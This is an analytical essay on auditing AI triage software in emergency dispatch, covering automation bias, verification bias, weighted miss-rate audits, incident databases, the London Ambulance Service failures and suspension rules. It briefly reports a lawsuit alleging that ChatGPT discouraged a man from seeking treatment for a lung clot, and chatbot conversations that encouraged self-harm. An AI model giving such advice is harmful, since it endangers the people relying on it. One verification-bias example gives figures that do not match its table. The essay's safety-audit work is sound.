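The experiments give little support for the idea that explanations help staff spot bad AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. In the intensive-care experiment, some participants also saw notes highlighting the relevant vital signs. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that these notes had very little influence, even when they didn't support the AI's prediction, because a solid red bar showing the prediction overwhelmed the notes.

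Reasons can even make wrong advice more persuasive. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, when the AI was wrong, physicians who saw no support for its advice in the sources it cited kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. Physicians who thought a source supported the advice kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The sources may not explain the whole gap, because the researchers didn't assign them at random and the cases with convincing sources may have been harder.

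A short fact that a dispatcher can check is probably more useful than an argument. "Caller said his lips are blue" lets the dispatcher ask again or remember that the caller was talking about a cold child at a bus stop. Nobody appears to have compared the two kinds of reason in live triage.

### Requiring a reason to lower a priority

A service can let staff raise a priority with one click but require a short reason to lower it, which makes the more dangerous change slightly harder. The closest evidence is from drug alerts, where single-hospital studies have found it feasible to make clinicians justify overriding a serious warning. Those studies show that staff will give reasons, but not that this makes patients safer. No study seems to have tested requiring a reason for changes in only one direction.

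Giving reasons takes little time because few cases need one. If staff lower 60 priorities a day and each reason takes ten seconds, the total is ten minutes. The larger risk is that staff will find giving a reason a nuisance and stop correcting overtriage. If they pick reasons from a menu, they may also choose the first item every time. Writing a specific observation, such as "speaking in full sentences, walked to the door", takes a little longer, but a later reviewer can compare it with the outcome.

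### Test cases and agreement targets

How much staff say they trust the AI is a poor guide to what they do. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them. A service can measure how often staff accept wrong advice by planting cases with known answers and incorrect AI recommendations. The trials described above did this in artificial settings, and it is unclear whether regular testing makes staff better at catching errors in real work.

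The test cases should be replays of finished calls, because a fake call in the live queue would delay a real one. They should also include long runs of correct advice, since people who expect half the answers to be wrong will check more carefully than usual. The results are more reliable for teams than for individuals. If a dispatcher catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 39% to 78%.

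Managers should not reward agreement with the AI. Suppose its advice is right in 90 of 100 cases. A dispatcher who always follows it agrees 100% of the time and catches no errors. A colleague who catches five of the ten errors and never rejects correct advice agrees 95% of the time, so a 98% agreement target would penalise the better dispatcher. In Seattle, dispatchers can ignore the prompts without penalty. This avoids the problem but doesn't show whether they ignore the right prompts.

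Penalties for wrong decisions aren't an obvious solution either. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, people who stood to lose money spent 40% longer on their first decision, but their accuracy barely changed.

### When the check costs too many seconds

All these remedies take time from someone who may have a caller on the line. In a suspected cardiac arrest, a ten-second confirmation step reduces the patient's chance of survival by nearly 2%, at the rate cited earlier, so the dispatcher should act on the alert and check it while help is on its way. If the proposal is to divert someone with a sore knee, the dispatcher can easily take ten seconds to check it first.

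For cases between these extremes, a service can compare what its staff would find by spending the same hour in different ways. Suppose 1% of the callers the software rates as low priority have an emergency.

| One hour of staff time | Cases | Emergencies among them | Share caught | Emergencies found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-second confirmation of every case | 720 | 7.2 | 5% | 0.36 |
| Six-minute review of random cases | 10 | 0.1 | 80% | 0.08 |
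| Six-minute review of suspicious cases | 10 | 1 | 80% | 0.80 |

With these invented figures, later checks use people better than quick confirmations only if something directs the checks to the right cases, such as a second call or an earlier disagreement between the dispatcher and the AI. Quick confirmations would be better if they caught more than about 11% of the emergencies. The Copenhagen dispatchers, who had the whole call to work with, recognised only 7% of the arrests the model missed. A later check helps only while the patient is still waiting, so the service has to do it within minutes.

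Software can also check afterward for cases that people missed. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* tested this on 3,902 emergency brain scans, 176 of which showed a bleed. The programs flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed, including eight that a second radiologist also missed. This kind of check doesn't delay the first decision, but someone has to review the false alarms.

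## Finding missed cases after the decision

Some emergencies get past both the software and the person checking it. They end up among the low-priority cases, which staff have the least reason to review. A service can still find many of them, and estimate how many it has not found, by tracing what happened to low-priority patients as well as urgent ones.

### How a poor system can look nearly perfect

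Suppose a thousand people call and 50 of them have a true emergency. The software gives 25 of the 50 a high priority and the other 25 a low one. Crews and hospitals examine everyone with a high priority, so the service learns about all 25 correct decisions. It learns about only one of the 25 missed emergencies, because that caller collapses in a shop. The service now knows of 26 emergencies, 25 of which the software flagged, so a manager reports a sensitivity of 96% when the true figure is 50%.

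Verification bias is the distortion that arises when staff check only some cases against the truth, usually the high-priority ones. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example from cancer screening, where most people with an abnormal scan have a biopsy but few with a normal scan do.

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
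|---|---|---|
| People screened | 100 | 400 |
| People who had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Cancers found | 50 | 5 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only 40 of the 400 people with normal scans had a biopsy. Those biopsies found 5 cancers, which implies about 50 in the whole group. Of the 100 people with abnormal scans, 75 had a biopsy, and 50 of those had cancer, which implies about 67 in that group. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

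The correction assumes that the people who had a biopsy resemble those with the same scan result who did not. In triage this is usually false, because the low-priority patients whom staff examine later tend to be those who got worse. The correction is also unstable when it depends on a handful of missed cases. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of one, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77% instead of 87%. Cronin and Vickers also discuss a real study of cervical screening that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no missed cases, though a single missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%.

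A service can deal with the first problem by choosing at random which low-priority cases to check. The only remedy for the second is to check more of them.

### Linking each decision to an outcome

The log must include every case, even those where the software gave no alert. For each case, it should record the score, the software version, the threshold, what the screen showed and what the dispatcher or nurse chose. The service then links each entry to hospital and death records to see whether the patient was admitted, needed intensive care or died within, say, seven days. If it can't match a patient to these records, it should record the outcome as unknown, because counting missing outcomes as "no emergency" makes the system look safer than it is.

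Danish researchers looked for cases that human dispatchers had missed. In *Preventable deaths following emergency medical dispatch* (2014), Andersen, Johnsen and colleagues linked 18 months of emergency calls to national registers, using each resident's identity number.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Calls passed to the three centres | 314,134 |
| With a valid identity number and triage code | 191,524 |
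| Given less than the highest priority | 94,488 |
| Died the same day | 192 |
| Had enough information for review | 152 |
| Death potentially preventable | 18 |

Three outside specialists listened to the calls and read the records. They judged that none of the 152 deaths was definitely preventable and that 18 were potentially preventable. In 13 of those 18, the call-taker had not used the triage protocol or had used it wrongly. One man found his 77-year-old mother on the floor and told the call-taker that she might have a broken arm. He also said twice that she had severe trouble breathing. The call-taker recorded a possible fracture, and her heart had stopped by the time the ambulance arrived.

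Andersen and colleagues found one potentially preventable death for every 5,249 lower-priority callers. That rate is reassuring, but they counted only deaths on the day of the call. This would miss a patient who died the next morning, or one who survived a stroke with a disability that faster treatment would have prevented. The count also excludes the 39% of calls without a usable identity number or code, some of which may have come from callers too ill or confused to give their details.

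Researchers can also start from a diagnosis and check what priority those patients' calls were given. *Prehospital triage of patients diagnosed with perforated peptic ulcer* found that patients with a bleeding or perforated ulcer got the highest priority less often than patients with five better-known emergencies, although their death rate was similar to that of two of the five groups. This method works well for finding conditions that triage systematically underrates, but it includes only patients who were eventually diagnosed.

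A registry can also make triage look less accurate than it is. *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway* linked 3,633 patients in a trauma registry to their emergency calls and found a sensitivity of 85% but a specificity of only 11%. The registry presumably leaves out most callers with minor injuries, so the 11% is a poor estimate of specificity for ordinary calls.

### One audit, from sample to miss rate

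Linked records don't show emergencies that no doctor recognised, so a service also needs people to review a random sample of low-priority cases. In an invented example, a service handled 20,000 calls last month. The software gave 2,000 of them a high priority and the other 18,000 a low priority. Of the high-priority calls, 600 proved to be emergencies.

Reviewers randomly draw 300 calls from just below the threshold and 300 from well below it. They check each caller's hospital and death records, and ring anyone whose records leave doubt. They do not see the software's score.

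| Low-priority calls | Total | Reviewed | Emergencies found | Calls each review represents | Estimated emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 3,000 | 300 | 12 | 10 | 120 |
| Well below the threshold | 15,000 | 300 | 2 | 50 | 100 |

1. Divide the size of each group by the number reviewed. This gives a weight of 10 for the first group and 50 for the second.
2. Multiply the emergencies found by the weight: 12 × 10 = 120 and 2 × 50 = 100.
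3. Add the two to estimate the missed emergencies: 220.
4. Add the 600 that the software caught, for a total of 820.
5. Divide: 220 / 820 = 27%. The software missed about 27% of emergencies, so its sensitivity was about 73%.

Without the weights, the service would count 14 missed emergencies against 600 caught and report a miss rate of 2%. *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing* used the same kind of weighting in an Indian cervical screening programme, so that the women with biopsy results could represent all 2,331 women in the study.

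The 27% is rough because about half of the estimated misses come from two calls. Finding 2 emergencies in 300 gives a 95% confidence interval of 12 to 358 among the 15,000. Even if the other group's 120 were exact, sensitivity could be anywhere from 56% to 82%. If reviewers had found no emergencies in the sample of 300, the upper limit would still be about 150 by the rule of three. At six minutes each, the 600 reviews take 60 hours of staff time. Pooling several months would narrow the range but make a fault that began last week harder to see.

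### Signals within minutes or hours

An audit finishes too late to help the patients in it. Some signs of undertriage appear while staff can still act.

| Signal | When it appears | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The patient or a relative calls again | Minutes to hours | People who are alone and pass out, or who trust that help is coming |
| The ambulance crew raises the priority | On arrival | Callers who got no ambulance |
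| Vital signs get worse | At the next observations | Patients nobody is monitoring, and strokes that leave vital signs normal |
| The patient returns to hospital | Hours to days | People who die at home or go to a different hospital |

People also ring again because the ambulance is late, and a patient whom the nurse triaged correctly can still deteriorate, so neither event alone shows that the original priority was wrong. A service should reassess the patient first, and only then review the original decision.

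The crew's assessment is probably the most useful of the four for routine monitoring, because it covers every patient an ambulance reaches. *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* used crew assessments in Sweden and found that dispatchers undertriaged less when they worked alone than when a nurse supported them. The researchers did not know what symptoms the callers had reported, so the difference may have arisen because nurses helped with harder calls.

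None of these signals can replace the audit, because they identify only patients who are seen again. The same selection produced the 96% in the first example.

### What the public failure data can show

The FDA collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. More than 98% concerned fewer than five products, mainly a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. Only two reports carry the FDA's code for software that triages scans, one for a malfunction and one for an injury. All 943 reports lacked the location of the event. Two reports were classed as deaths, but in both the person reporting said the device was not to blame.

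A lack of reports in such databases is weak evidence that a device is safe. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices, of which manufacturers recalled 43. The researchers searched the FDA's reports and safety notices from 18 European countries and found nothing in either for 826 of the devices, but those 826 included 22 of the 43 recalled devices.

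AI incident databases cover software that is not a medical device, but they depend on press coverage, so they miss prioritization errors that nobody noticed. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the reports in the AI Incident Database come almost exclusively from English-language media, and the database includes only a small fraction of the incidents that the media cover.

Coroners can examine a single death in far more detail and compel people to give evidence, but they see only the deaths that someone refers to them, and they may not know that software played a part. Lawsuits can also force organisations to disclose records, but this stops if the parties settle. American Medical Response's settlement over Pamela Hogan's ten-hour wait for an ambulance in Seattle is confidential, and legal experts told EMS1 that this limits what the public can learn (*AMR settles wrongful death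 lawsuit over Seattle woman's 10-hour ambulance wait*, 2026). Journalists uncovered both that case and the city's AI prompts, but they look for striking stories and could not calculate a miss rate for waits that the city does not track.

None of these sources establishes that an AI triage error killed or injured a particular patient. The closest recent claim is a lawsuit over a consumer chatbot. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that Scott Winters sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs. OpenAI says the chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals, and no court has ruled on the claim. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 FDA reports on AI devices of all kinds, 16% of which described actual harm.

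I think the lack of a confirmed death is weak evidence that the software is safe, because confirming one would require someone to trace a low-priority patient, find the software's score and show that faster help would have saved them. Researchers have hardly begun to look for such cases. Of the 18 studies of AI in dispatch that Lee and colleagues reviewed, only one analysed errors made after the software went into use.

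### Why counts of reports are not error rates

The 16% is a share of reports, not patients, and nobody knows how many patients the devices assessed. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a count of incidents combines how often people use a system, how often each use causes harm, and how likely people are to report the harm.

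Suppose two dispatch products each handle 100,000 calls. The first misses 20 emergencies, and its customers trace outcomes carefully and report 10 of them. The second misses 200, but its customers rarely trace outcomes and report 2. The second product misses ten times as many emergencies but looks five times safer if judged by the number of reported misses.

One report can also represent many harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbot conversations in 2025 that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 entries and estimated that these represented about 10,000 to 110,000 conversations. A service can use reports to learn how a system can fail, but it needs its own audit to find out how often that happens.

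### London, 1992

Besides making single wrong decisions, a dispatch system can fail for a whole city at once, as London's did in 1992. The software contained no machine learning, but it chose which ambulance to send, a decision staff had previously made. The account below comes from South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993).

For months, staff had used the software alongside printed copies of each call and overruled its choices when they looked wrong. At 7 a.m. on 26 October, managers removed the paper, rearranged the control room and told staff to use only the ambulances that the computer proposed. The software still had 81 known faults, two of them classed as causing severe loss of service.

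The software needed almost perfect information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free. It worked while few calls were coming in, but as the day got busier, errors reinforced each other.

1. Radio black spots and wrongly pressed buttons left the computer with false positions for some ambulances.
2. It sent two ambulances to one patient, or passed over the nearest.
3. Each discrepancy generated a warning message. The messages piled up, slowed the system and scrolled off the screen before staff could read them.
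4. Patients waited longer and rang again, which added to the calls. At the peak, the phone rang for an average of about ten minutes before anyone answered.

At one point staff cleared the queue of warnings to speed the system up, which probably caused them to lose track of more patients. The service returned to a partly manual method on the afternoon of 27 October, more than a day after the changeover.

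Ambulances carried fewer patients than average on both days, although managers blamed unusually high demand. The inquiry concluded that the computer's design was at fault. The computer had not broken down, and the inquiry found that it "did what it had been designed to do".

The ambulance dispatch computer broke down on 4 November. A programmer had left in code that used up a little memory each time an ambulance set out, and after three weeks none was left. The standby computer did not take over, because nobody had tested it with the arrangement then in use. Staff checked the voice recordings to make sure they had lost no calls, then went back to paper. It was shortly after 2 a.m. and there were few calls, so there was little disruption.

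It is uncertain how many people the failure harmed. The Independent reported that the service had given evidence at more than 20 coroners' courts since the breakdown. The inquiry stated that no coroner's court had concluded that a late ambulance caused a death. This doesn't prove that the delays were harmless, because it is hard to show that a particular patient would have lived if the ambulance had arrived sooner.

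### What a fallback needs

A fallback needs a way to detect the failure, a manual procedure that staff have practised, and a rule for switching to it. London Ambulance Service needed all three again in the first hours of 2017, when its newer dispatch system failed on the busiest night of the year. Its *Report on the New Year’s Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) traces the failure to an upgrade 18 months earlier that stopped the database from emptying its deleted files. As in 1992, a small fault had used up the computer's capacity until the system was too slow to work.

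Both crashes built up gradually, so an alarm on memory or storage might have given warning. In the 26 October failure the computer was still running, so detecting it would have needed an alarm based on unanswered calls and waiting patients. Failures can be harder to notice when the AI only raises alerts. In Copenhagen, for example, a blank screen could mean either a safe call or an overloaded server. One solution is to play the software a recording of a known cardiac arrest every few minutes. If no alert follows, each dispatcher's screen should show that the AI is off.

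When the computer failed in London on New Year's Day 2017, staff used paper cards with the same triage questions. They had trained on the cards, but the cards were much slower. London normally gets 700 to 800 calls between midnight and 6 a.m., but more than 2,500 on New Year's Day. The paper system could not keep up, and other emergency services answered 494 calls. Treatment may have been delayed for one patient who died. That April, staff used the same paper method during planned maintenance, from a quiet period overnight until 1.30 p.m., with no measurable delays. Testing a fallback when there are few calls therefore does not show whether it can handle heavy demand.

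The rule for switching to paper should specify the measurement, the limit and the person on shift who decides, so that nobody has to phone a director while calls go unanswered. It should also cover the return to the computer system. In 2017 the computer was available again within 90 minutes, but staff needed four more hours to get back to normal, partly because they had to enter the paper records. The review recommended giving each paper form its own number so that staff could match the call to the ambulance record afterwards. Without these numbers, the outcome data will also have a gap for the period of the outage.

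### When to suspend a system

A service should decide before launch what would make it stop using the software, because regulators may act too late to help. In the study by Ren and colleagues, the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. The limits below are examples, and each service would have to set its own.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The test recording produces no alert | Switch to the fallback at once |
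| A patient suffers serious harm after the software lowered a priority or suggested diversion | Stop all lowering and diversion until reviewers have searched past calls for the same fault |
| An audit puts the whole range for sensitivity below the agreed minimum | Suspend the software |
| The range includes the minimum | Let the software only raise priorities, and enlarge the audit |
| The service can't trace outcomes for more than a tenth of low-priority cases | Stop lowering and diversion |
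| The share of calls flagged changes sharply, or the supplier changes the model | Hide the output from staff and test it again |

If the minimum were 80%, the audit in the worked example would lead to the fourth response, because its range of 56% to 82% includes that minimum. The fifth would apply to Seattle, which does not track how long callers sent to the nurse line wait. Without such records, nobody can show that the software is safe, even though nobody has shown it to be dangerous.

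Triggers based on small numbers will sometimes go off by chance. If a service normally finds two severe misses a month, it will find five or more about once every 19 months even if nothing is wrong, and six or more about once every five years. A lower trigger catches a real fault sooner but causes more needless suspensions.

Those suspensions can lead to deaths if the software was finding emergencies that staff miss. Several of the responses therefore only stop it from lowering priorities and leave its warnings on. The rule also needs a condition for restarting the software, such as correct answers on the calls it got wrong and a new audit with its output hidden from staff. Without such a condition, a supervisor who is short of ambulances may simply turn it back on.
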